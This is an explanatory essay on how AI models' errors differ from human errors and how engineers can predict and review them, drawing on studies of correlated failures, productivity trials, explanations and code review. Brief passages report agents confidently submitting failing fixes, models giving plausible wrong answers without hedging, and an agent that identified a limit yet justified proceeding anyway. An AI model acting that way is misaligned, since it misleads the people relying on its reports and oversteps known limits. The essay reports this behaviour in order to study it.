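Human mistakes are often predictable. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders point out that people mostly go wrong at the edge of their knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus question wrong will usually get others wrong too, and will often admit to not knowing much calculus. Mistakes also become more common when people are tired or distracted. Casinos rotate their dealers for this reason, and hospital staff count the instruments after an operation.

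Schneier and Sanders argued that language models' errors follow no such pattern. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats, and it would be just as confident either way.

The first part of that claim, that errors are spread evenly, no longer fits the best models. The errors Kelly and colleagues found are concentrated in questions with pictures, so an engineer can at least be more careful with drawings than with algebra. But errors within a topic are still hard to locate. When one of the top 12 models made any mistake in a group of four questions, it usually failed only one and got the other three right on every try. Three correct readings of similar drawings are therefore weak evidence that a model will read the fourth correctly.

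The claim about confidence has held up better. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that early models often gave no usable answer to a question they couldn't handle. Larger models trained to follow instructions gave a plausible wrong answer instead, and were no more likely to decline as the questions got harder. Human checkers frequently accepted wrong answers, even on questions they could tell were difficult. The researchers suspected that developers had caused some of this by penalizing hedged answers.

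Some newer models do express doubt. Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they got wrong in *Humanity's First Exam*, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. These figures come from a language model that labelled the answers, and a second one put Anthropic's figure at 26%. More importantly, the labels cover only wrong answers. If a model hedges just as often when it is right, users can't rely on its doubts to spot errors.

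Coding agents also test their own work, but a passing self-test seems to be weak evidence that the code works. *FeatureArc* (2026) gave agents software features to build and change in stages, and checked each stage with hidden tests. Agents passed the hidden tests in 50.4% of all stages, compared with 52.7% of stages where their own final test had passed and 45.2% where it had failed. Among stages that followed a failed one, only 24.5% of those with a passing final self-test passed the hidden tests. An agent that has misunderstood a request can write the same misunderstanding into its test.

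An agent may also submit a fix every time, even when the fix is wrong. In Mehta's *Confident and Wrong* (2026), GPT-5 produced a fix in all 250 of its runs on a set of software bugs, but only 44% of the fixes passed the projects' tests. Someone who saw only that every run produced a fix would have had no reason to suspect that the other 56% had failed.

*AgentAbstain* (2026), which tested whether agents hold back when they should, found that they responded reliably to explicit signals, such as a tool error, but often missed implicit ones, such as a request for something spatially impossible. In several cases, a model correctly identified a limit and then justified proceeding anyway. An engineer who noticed that a bracket had to pass through a solid wall would tell the client before anyone cut any steel.

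### One mistake in every copy

When an engineer forgets to check the top bolt, one bracket fails. But a language model runs as many identical copies, so a flaw in it can affect everyone who asks a similar question.

Suppose 1,000 engineers at different firms each design a bracket, and each has a 1% chance of leaving out the bolt. About 10 brackets will be faulty, and rarely more than 20. Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same model, with a 1% chance that it always leaves out the bolt. The expected number of faulty brackets is still 10, but there is a 99% chance that every bracket is sound and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are faulty.

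Most real cases lie between these two. If n designs each fail with probability p, and r is the correlation between the failures of any two, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

√( n p (1 − p) (1 + (n − 1) r) )

For the 1,000 brackets, this spread is about 3 when r is 0 and about 100 when r is 1. When r is only 0.1, it is already about 32, ten times as wide as for independent engineers. Even a mild tendency to repeat mistakes therefore makes a very bad year much more likely, although the average doesn't change.

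Copies of a model don't always give the same answer, because a model normally picks its words partly at random. But *Humanity's First Exam* shows that many errors repeat. If each try had an independent 3% chance of failing, a model would get 16 out of 16 only about 61% of the time. The top five models did so 86% of the time, because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the lost points came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

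The same thing happens with code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), discussing Mehta's study, notes that a model can repeatedly produce the same wrong fix and describe it with the same confidence each time. It treats the study as directional evidence only, because Mehta tested four models on 50 tasks.

Running a model several times and taking the most common answer will therefore remove errors that vary between runs, but not those that recur. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking the question in slightly different ways, which would annoy a person but is practical with a model. This should work better, given how often a model failed on just one of four similar questions. Some of those questions had different correct answers, though, so they didn't directly test rewording. Checking the answer with a different model helps less than it might, because models share some errors.

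One advantage of identical copies is that once a developer has found and corrected a flaw, an update can remove it from all of them, whereas 1,000 engineers would each have to learn about the bolt.

### Failures that any route can produce

Human engineering also fails in surprising ways. In 1981, two suspended walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell into a crowded lobby and killed 114 people. In the original design, both walkways hung from the same long steel rods. A change during construction replaced each long rod with two shorter ones, so that the lower walkway hung from the upper one. That doubled the load on the connections that held up the upper walkway. The engineers approved the change, though they could have found the doubled load with one line of arithmetic.

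People also make some of the errors that seem strange in machines. Schneier and Sanders note that small changes in wording can alter a model's answers, but that they also alter people's answers to opinion polls. In *Humanity's First Exam*, three out of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened.

Several of the failures above would occur no matter how the designer reasoned. No designer can reliably meet a requirement that nobody has stated and that the job doesn't imply. The requirements in SWE-Gate came from reviewers' comments on other people's code, so the original contributors had missed them as well. Even experts can disagree about what a problem implies. In one EngiAgent problem, an annotator thought the battery should be required to finish with at least as much charge as it started with. The final decision was that this was only a preference,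 because the problem didn't ask for it. A machine that reasoned exactly like an engineer could have reached either conclusion.

A fix that passes an incomplete test can be wrong whether a person or an AI wrote it. Errors repeat when the same model is used everywhere. Even a model that perfectly copied one excellent engineer would bring that engineer's blind spots to every firm that used it. Human engineers face a similar problem, since a mistake in a design code can be repeated in every structure that follows the code.

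Models' failure to warn users about likely errors seems to depend more on training than on how the models solve problems. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues suspect that developers penalized hedging. If so, developers could reward hedging when an answer is likely to be wrong, without changing the model's approach to the problem.

The failures most closely tied to AI's different route are misreading pictures that people read easily and leaving out safety margins that engineers add from habit. More human-like reasoning might prevent some of these failures, but it isn't always necessary. For the steel rod, lowering the stress limit from 250 megapascals to 125 is enough to make the same search return a cross-section of 80 square millimetres.

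## How engineers predict where a machine will fail

An engineer can fix the search for the steel rod by lowering the stress limit, but only after realizing that the search will leave no safety margin. Nobody has time to check everything a machine produces, so engineers have to predict where it will fail and look there. People usually assume that a colleague who can solve hard problems can be left alone with easy ones. This works because people learn the easy material first and build on it, but the same assumption can be wrong for language models.

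### A better average with worse surprises

Suppose model X gets 95% of hard tasks and 80% of easy ones right, while model Y gets 60% and 99%. On an equal mix of hard and easy tasks, X averages 87.5% and Y 79.5%, so a firm that compares averages will choose X. But an engineer who checks only the hard tasks will miss errors in 20% of the easy ones with X and only 1% with Y.

Out of 50 hard and 50 easy tasks, X lets 10 faulty easy results through and Y an average of 0.5. But if the checks catch every fault, the engineer has to redo 20 hard tasks with Y and only 2.5 with X. Y therefore prevents 9.5 missed errors but requires the engineer to redo 17.5 more hard tasks. That is worthwhile if a missed error is more than about 1.8 times as bad as having to redo a hard task, which it would be for a bracket that could fall on someone.

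An engineer who knows X's pattern can check the easy tasks instead. Then only 2.5 errors get through, and the engineer redoes 10 easy tasks and no hard ones. That makes X the better choice for many jobs.

Experienced programmers tend to give machines the easier work. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 developers and surveyed 99 others. The developers considered coding agents suitable for straightforward, well-described tasks but not for complex ones. They also reported checking the results, which would protect them from X's errors, but the checking varied in the observed sessions. Nine developers working in their own field reviewed every change, while three working outside theirs watched what the program did without necessarily reading the code.

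People may not notice how often they hand trivial tasks to AI. In one test in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost no participants said they would use AI to work out what day is two days after Monday, but more than 21% did.

### What people infer from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of people judging what a model can do. In each example, a person estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 standard test tasks, ranging from arithmetic to law.

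For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their first estimate. Their revisions followed a fairly regular pattern. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict from the text which pairs would lead someone to revise. Given one pair that had led to a revision and one that hadn't, BERT ranked them correctly about 81% of the time. It predicted a 46% chance of a revision after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change expectations about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to change them. This fits the colleague inference, in which people who see someone fail at an easy task doubt that person's ability at all harder ones.

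Vafa and colleagues also show how a better model can do worse when people choose its tasks. One model might be able to do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who tries both may correctly limit the first to arithmetic but trust the second with all mathematics. If the three kinds of question are equally common, the second model gets a third of its questions wrong, while the first gets none wrong.

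To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared eight of them, up to GPT-4, with people's expectations. Let b be a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will answer a question correctly, and let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score for that question is

y b + α (1 − y)(1 − b)

The weight α is larger when mistakes are more serious. It is 1 for someone who uses a model whenever they are at least 50% sure of it, and 99 for someone who has to be 99% sure. GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold, 0.569, and the worst at the 99% threshold, 0.379.

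The second result is weaker than it sounds. At the 99% threshold, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, and the beliefs were BERT's estimates of what people would think. The researchers also divided each total by the highest score the model could have reached. With α at 99, the resulting score reflects almost entirely the average doubt people have about the questions a model gets wrong, however few those are, so GPT-4 could come last while making the fewest mistakes. The calculus example still shows that a stronger model can do worse in use, but these scores are poor evidence of how often that happens.

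Nobody seems to have repeated the survey with current models. The closest recent experiment is *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), which showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded.

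More errors led to lower bids, averaging 27, 24 and 21 cents. Someone who took the error rates at face value would have valued the chance at 45, 35 and 25 cents, a much larger drop. But participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so they may also have doubted their own skill.

The researchers expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, as two earlier studies had suggested. The average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a strange pattern of failure if they can see it clearly. People know what a calculator can and can't do and rely on it without hesitation, even though it is nothing like a person. Both patterns in the experiment were easy to spot, because the tool failed at one end of the range of difficulty. Engineers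 also need to know whether people bid less on the particular diagrams the tool was likely to get wrong, and an average bid can't show that.

### Errors that people can learn

An error boundary is the line between the cases a machine gets right and those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested which boundaries people can learn, using a game set on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin judged whether each passing object was defective. A worker who accepted its verdict gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. The worker could also press a button to get the correct answer, for no gain or loss. Accepting therefore made money on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Workers could not judge the objects themselves, so they could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin failed.

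For one worker, Marvin failed on every small circle and nothing else. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles, but then lost more money on small blue ones. The worker took about 45 rounds to start distrusting Marvin on small circles of any colour.

Workers did better when a single rule like this described all the errors than when there were two, and worse when the objects had more features to keep track of. Randomness in the errors made the task harder still. If Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, but never on others, workers still improved with practice. If it failed on 85% of those objects and 15% of all others, they hardly improved and made the best choice only about half the time. The rule was still well worth learning, because workers who accepted Marvin's verdict lost an average of 13 cents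 on each object that fitted it and gained an average of 1 cent on each of the rest.

Each condition had only 25 workers, recruited online. The researchers dropped the worst-performing quarter to remove people who weren't trying, so the results probably overstate how well people in general learn. Engineers may also understand why a machine fails at something, an advantage that the game removed.

Even so, language models resemble the hardest version of the game. Their errors cluster in some topics, such as reading drawings, but it is hard to tell where within those topics the errors will occur.

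People who know where a machine fails can also arrange the work around it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers had sabotaged the players' AI helpers. One helper failed whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of Marines. A player who knew this could lure the enemies out of that corner and keep using the helper. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent AI may make a better teammate than a more capable but complicated one.

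### Updates that move the errors

What people learn about a machine can become wrong when its developer replaces it. Bansal and several of the same colleagues studied this too, and *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) is a short version of that work. They measure how compatible an update is by the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

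compatibility = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

Researchers found that updating a machine to be more accurate can make the person and machine perform worse as a team if the new version fails on cases where people had learned to trust the old one.

Suppose a firm designs 80 steel brackets and 20 carbon-fibre ones. The old model gets all the steel brackets right but only 10 of the carbon-fibre ones, for an accuracy of 90%. The engineers know this, so they check every carbon-fibre bracket and no steel ones, and no faulty bracket leaves the office. The new model gets 76 of the steel brackets and 19 of the carbon-fibre ones right, for an accuracy of 95%. If the engineers still check only the carbon-fibre brackets, four faulty steel brackets leave the office. Assuming the new model gets the same 10 carbon-fibre brackets right as the old one, compatibility is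 still about 96%, so a change can be dangerous even when the compatibility score is high.

Firms that use language models may face this every few weeks, as developers release new versions. The worker in the game needed about 45 rounds, with feedback after each, to learn one simple rule. An engineer who saw the result of one task per working day would need nine weeks to get as much feedback, and by then the firm might have switched models. Better test scores can also encourage people to check less. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) warns that strong benchmark results may lead practitioners to expect the same gains on untested tasks.

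Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers train each update to avoid new errors on cases that users have learned to trust, even if this slightly lowers accuracy. Engineers usually can't influence that training, but they can keep a set of past tasks with known answers, run it on each new version before using it, and look for wrong answers that the previous version got right. In the bracket example, they would learn that they now have to check the steel ones too. If an update makes errors rare enough on every kind of task, outdated checking habits will do little harm.

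### Did the help save time?

Engineers also have to judge whether a machine is helping at all. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial in which METR tested this. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks from large software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a random draw then decided whether they could use it. When AI was allowed, they could still choose to work without it.

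| | Change in time with AI allowed | A one-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' belief after the study | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

Outside experts did worse. Economists forecast a 39% saving and machine-learning experts 38%.

The developers were reasonably good at estimating how long a task would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't, where 1 would be a perfect match. But they misjudged how AI affected those times. If they had known which tasks AI would slow down, they could have avoided most of the lost time by doing those tasks without it. Some said that AI made the work less tiring, which may be why it felt faster even though it took longer.

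Becker and colleagues warn against applying the slowdown to other settings. The developers already knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to contribute, and fewer than half had used the main AI tool before. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown is 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown would be far from the 20% saving the developers thought they had made. The trial measured time, so it shows how well people judge the overall benefit of AI, not how well they predict particular errors.

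Developers' enthusiasm for AI made the results of METR's next trial harder to interpret. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks, with newer tools. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had taken part before and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include no change. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. The true time saving is therefore probably larger, but the trial can't show by how much.

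A reanalysis suggests that developers have some idea of where AI helps. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial time saving, compared with 6% overall. The data are noisy, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

People's estimates of the benefit are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people estimated a gain of at least ten times on two or more of the questions about value. METR could inspect public work by two of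 them and concluded that both were overstating the gain. The sample wasn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot from November 2026, avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI by having everyone use it. Participants were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, to make a program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. That is good evidence of progress between models, but it can't show whether the survey's threefold speed-up is right, because nobody worked without AI.

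### Robot programmers against the clock

Engineers judged an AI agent's help more accurately in an October 2026 study of industrial robotics, *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026). The study followed four engineers at a German firm that programs factory robots. On the first day, each engineer worked on six kinds of task, three with an AI agent and three without. Eight weeks later, three of the engineers returned and swapped, so they did each kind of task both ways.

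The engineers finished 4 of 21 tasks within the time limit with the agent and 14 of 21 without it. Their manager also rated the programs made with the agent lower on how well they worked.

The engineers mostly noticed that the agent wasn't helping. After the first day, they reported spending more time on tasks with the agent and rated those tasks as slightly harder. By the end of the second day, their agreement that it improved their results had fallen from 2.5 to 1.67 on a five-point scale. They also recognized that it did help with one kind of task, writing many similar movement routines. They were less accurate about speed. After the second day, they still leaned towards saying that the agent sped up their work, at 3.33 out of 5, though they had finished only one of nine tasks with it that day.

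The time limits may explain some of the difference from METR's first trial. An engineer who runs out of time with the agent is very likely to notice, especially after finishing a similar task without it. METR's developers did each task only once and had no such comparison.

Fares and Herbold's case study is too small to support firm conclusions. The manager knew which programs the engineers had made with the agent, and the researchers changed the agent's setup between the two days. Because customers' code was confidential, the agent used GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model running on the firm's own server, so the results provide little evidence about how stronger models would perform.

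The researchers' own prediction was wrong too. They had earlier found that a language model could make small, isolated changes to robot programs, such as renaming variables or reversing a movement. So they expected the agent to do best on the three kinds of task built around such changes, but it did worst on those. In the full tasks, the engineers had to combine many small changes within an existing program, and they asked the agent to make even trivial edits. The agent often responded by rewriting large parts of the code, and lost solutions that had been correct.

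## How explanations and plans affect the review of a machine's work

Engineers who can't predict where a machine will fail have to review its output. A language model's output usually comes with an account of the work, which may be a justification, a list of steps or a plan written beforehand. Between colleagues, such accounts are useful partly because people struggle to explain clearly something they got wrong, but a language model can write a clear explanation even when its answer is wrong.

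### When an explanation is evidence

An explanation is evidence for an answer only if it is more likely to appear when the answer is right than when it is wrong. Suppose an engineer gets 80% of a certain kind of question right, and gives a clear account of 90% of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 72 are right with a clear account and 6 are wrong with one. A clear account therefore raises the chance that the answer is right from 80% to about 92%:

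P(right, given a clear account) = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.92

A muddled account is informative too. It accompanies 8 right answers and 14 wrong ones, so the chance falls to 36%.

Now suppose a machine is also right 80% of the time but gives a clear account of 95% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. Out of 100 answers, 95 come with a clear account, and 76 of those are right, which is still 80%, so the clarity doesn't help the reviewer judge whether an answer is right. These rates are invented, but the machine's are plausible. In the EngiAgent experiments, solutions that broke a limit often read as well as those that didn't.

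A reviewer can get evidence about whether a machine's answer is right by checking its explanation, even if the explanation doesn't describe how the machine reached the answer. Claude, for example, explained 36 + 59 using the schoolbook method but had computed the sum differently. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and the reviewer finds a fault in 60% of the wrong answers and wrongly suspects one in 5% of the right answers. Then 76 right answers and 8 wrong ones pass, so an answer that passes is about 90% likely to be right.

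The value of an explanation also depends on the decision it informs. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) measures that value by how much the explanation can be expected to improve a particular decision. If a firm uses a result only when it is at least 90% likely to be right, only the engineer's clear account changes what the firm does. The paper also distinguishes the best anyone could do with an explanation from what people actually do with it, since readers may miss a useful clue.

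### Visual puzzles and logical arguments

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on how people use explanations. The participants were university students in science and engineering who earned money for each correct answer.

In the first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles in which they had to pick the missing panel of a pattern. They answered each puzzle alone, then again after seeing an AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either text or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected the AI's output.

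| | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. Nobody answered a third time without an explanation, so some of the added confidence may have come from taking another look.

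The second experiment divided 100 students into five groups of 20. One group worked without the AI, and the others saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option. Each student attempted ten hard puzzles, chosen so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. The researchers counted how often students rejected a wrong answer and found the right one.

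Students with written explanations recovered from the AI's errors in 13 of 80 cases (16.2%), and students with probabilities did so in 30 of 80 (37.5%). But the differences in recovery across the four AI-assisted groups were not statistically significant (p = .055), so they could be due to chance. The explanations also came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a specialized image network, so one set of errors may have been easier to spot. Overall accuracy in the AI-assisted groups ranged from 53.5% to 60.5%, with no significant differences between them. A student who accepted every AI answer would have scored 60%.

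The paper's first version made a stronger claim. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), it was titled "The Persuasion Paradox", and its abstract stated that fluent explanations "systematically increase user confidence and reliance on AI". In August 2026, Cohen and colleagues changed the title and concluded that no kind of support works best for every task.

Their third experiment is a good reason for that change. They gave 80 students ten logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test and again used an AI that answered six correctly.

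| What students saw | Correct overall | Accepted the AI's right answers | Recovered from the AI's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With the AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With the AI's probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Here the AI's explanations helped students both accept right answers and catch wrong ones, and only the group that received them did better than the AI alone. That group's overall accuracy was significantly higher than every other group's. The evidence on error recovery is less certain, because the paper gives the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, and one of the two is probably a copying error. Even with the best support, students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

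Cohen and colleagues suggest that the format of the task partly explains the contrast. A reader can compare a written claim about an argument directly with the argument, but has to translate a written description of a visual pattern back into shapes. The logic experiment also used a newer model, ChatGPT-5, which may have written better explanations.

Probabilities, like explanations, are useful to a reviewer only if they help separate right answers from wrong ones. On the logic questions, a high probability did little to help, because the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. On the visual puzzles, the probabilities were more spread out.

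### The cost of checking

Earlier research had suggested that explanations were a poor safeguard. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues from the University of Washington and Microsoft, found that adding explanations could make people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct (as described in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*).

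In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking a machine against the benefit of being right, and that many explanations don't reduce that effort. They tested this in five studies in which, according to SmarterArticles, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI.

When the task was hard to do alone, people who saw explanations used them and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and accepted more wrong answers. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were offered a bonus for correct ones. This suggests that they didn't accept wrong answers only because the explanations sounded convincing, since a bonus should then have made little difference.

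Some engineering work is much easier to check than other work. A reviewer can repeat the bracket calculation in a minute. A paragraph on why one metal square improves a pixelated antenna saves no effort, because checking it takes a full simulation, and after running one the reviewer no longer needs the paragraph. Longer arguments are also harder to check. The person's argument about the dominoes takes a few seconds to check, while DeepSeek-R1's much longer one contains a contradiction that a tired reader could miss.

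Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. Communications of the ACM describes an experiment in which Zana Buçinca and colleagues recruited 200 people online and tested devices, such as checklists and timers, that prevented a quick response. When the simulated AI gave wrong suggestions, people did better with these devices than with explanations. But participants disliked the devices, which mainly helped people already inclined to think hard. An engineering firm can require reviewers to complete a checklist even if they dislike it, but it can't ensure that they do so thoughtfully.

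### Plans and plain traces

The layout of an explanation may also affect how well people can check it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six layouts in a study of 50 participants recruited through university classes. One layout was a plain step-by-step trace. Others showed a plan followed by its execution, or split the problem into ordered subproblems.

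GPT-5 wrote all the text. The problems covered arithmetic, factual questions and logic, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-5 solved correctly in all six layouts. They then inserted a single error into some of the traces. Participants had to say which step was wrong, if any. A false alarm means a participant didn't accept a correct trace as error-free.

| Layout | Voted most helpful (of 50) | False alarms on correct traces | Picked the right step in flawed traces |
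|---|---|---|---|
| Plain trace | 11 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) |
| Ordered subproblems | 11 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured layouts but check plain traces better. The evidence for parts of this conclusion is weak. The plan layout won by two votes, and its higher rate of false alarms is due to three responses. The researchers report no significance tests for either difference.

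If the false-alarm rates held up in a larger study, they would mainly affect the reviewer's time. If 80 of 100 answers were right, a reviewer would question about 15 of those 80 with the plan layout and 6 with the plain trace.

The gap in finding the faulty step is much larger and harder to attribute to chance. With both layouts, participants questioned nearly all the flawed traces, but with the plan they often blamed a different step from the faulty one. Structure alone can't be the cause, since people found the faulty step almost as often with subproblems as with the plain trace. The results may also depend on where the researchers put the errors. These participants also knew they were looking for errors, which were in about half of the traces. Engineers reviewing a mostly reliable machine may pay less attention.

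Participants also rated whether they would verify the reasoning before using it, from 1 (definitely) to 5 (would not). Answers without reasoning averaged 1.84, and the five layouts that showed reasoning averaged between 2.30 and 2.64. Seeing reasoning seems to make people less inclined to check. That is reasonable if they checked the answer while reading, but not if they only skimmed.

A plan can be more useful before the work starts, when it is easy to change. If an agent proposes to size the bracket's arm, draw the plate and export the drawing, a reviewer can see that the plan doesn't include checking the bolts. But the plan won't reveal a wrong number in a later calculation. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites an experiment in which 248 people used an agent for everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying online. The quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement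 in carrying it out affected the user's trust, how well calibrated that trust was, and how well the user and agent performed together.

### Finished work that nobody understood

In real projects, the person reviewing a machine's work has often directed it too. For *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use a coding agent while thinking aloud. The participants, who were designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists, had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The company had used the same task to assess job applicants.

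The data didn't record who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so participants needed a substitute. Without guidance, the agent tended to build the substitute from the same measurements it then used for prediction. For example, it might label everyone who works more than 50 hours a week as likely to leave, then predict that label from hours worked. Such a model predicts the label almost perfectly but gives no evidence about who will actually leave.

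Fifteen participants produced a trained model, and 11 of those models had this flaw. None of the 11 participants noticed it, including four the researchers classed as data science experts.

The researchers rated how much of the decision-making each participant kept. Participants who kept more understood their work better (a correlation of 0.73) but finished less of it (−0.59). Two designers completed every part of the task but scored zero on questions about what they had built.

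According to the paper's abstract, people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Participants who understood their work well scored 62% for validity, compared with 51% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The time limit probably also made it harder for participants to both understand their work and finish it than it was for the job applicants, who had several days.

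Some participants asked the agent for reassurance. One asked whether the result included everything in the instructions, and another had agents criticize each other's work. Both finished the whole task, but neither noticed the flaw in their model. An agent's approval of its own work is evidence that the work is good only if the agent would have objected to bad work.

Careful reading was not enough either. Two designers read the agent's output closely but lacked the knowledge to judge it, and both scored 38% for validity. In a separate exercise without AI, participants reviewed an analysis containing deliberate errors. More than half caught most of the errors visible in the text, but nobody caught a passage that treated near-zero correlations (−0.005) as meaningful negative ones. To notice it, they would have had to compare the sentence with the number it described.

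People who trusted AI more before the session were more confident in their results, but their results were no better. Ma and colleagues describe their findings as hypotheses for larger studies, since a study of 20 people from one company can't show how common these patterns are.

Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, found a similar split between results and understanding among ten experienced developers who used an agent on unfamiliar code. One developer couldn't explain a program that passed most of the tests, while another gave a good explanation of a program that passed few. Developers in the groups that relied most on the agent for checks did the least testing of their own. Because the study had only ten developers, this may reflect a few people's habits.

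### What code reviewers say and do

Software teams already have a formal step for this kind of judgement, in which one developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and another decides whether it can go into the program. In a survey reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked each of 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI.

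In the survey, 64.9% of respondents initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, 24.3% trusted both equally, and 10.9% trusted AI-written changes more. Most (61.1%) said they required more evidence before approving AI-written code. The survey also asked what most often convinces them to approve a change, and what they do when one part is probably fine but they can't verify it in time.

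| | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Convinced by reasoning through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Convinced by tests of the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Convinced by an explanation | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| Block the change if they can't verify a part in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |

These answers fit the idea that a clear account from a machine is weaker evidence than one from a colleague, although the drop for explanations alone could be due to chance. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." Reviewers were also less likely to ask for clarification (50.0% compared with 70.9%), perhaps because whoever submitted the code may not understand it either.

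Unclear ownership was also a reason to pause the review for 29.3% of respondents when AI had written the code and 14.6% when a person had. But missing or weak tests stopped reviewers about equally often in both cases, so they hadn't adopted a different technical standard for AI.

The survey recorded what reviewers say they do, and the question about human-written code always came first, which may have encouraged contrasting answers about AI. Rahman and colleagues also summarize an experiment by Singh and colleagues, who asked 385 developers to accept or reject code changes labelled as written by a person or by AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex.

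Records of real reviews suggest that developers become less cautious about AI-written code as they review more of it. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 developers through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period.

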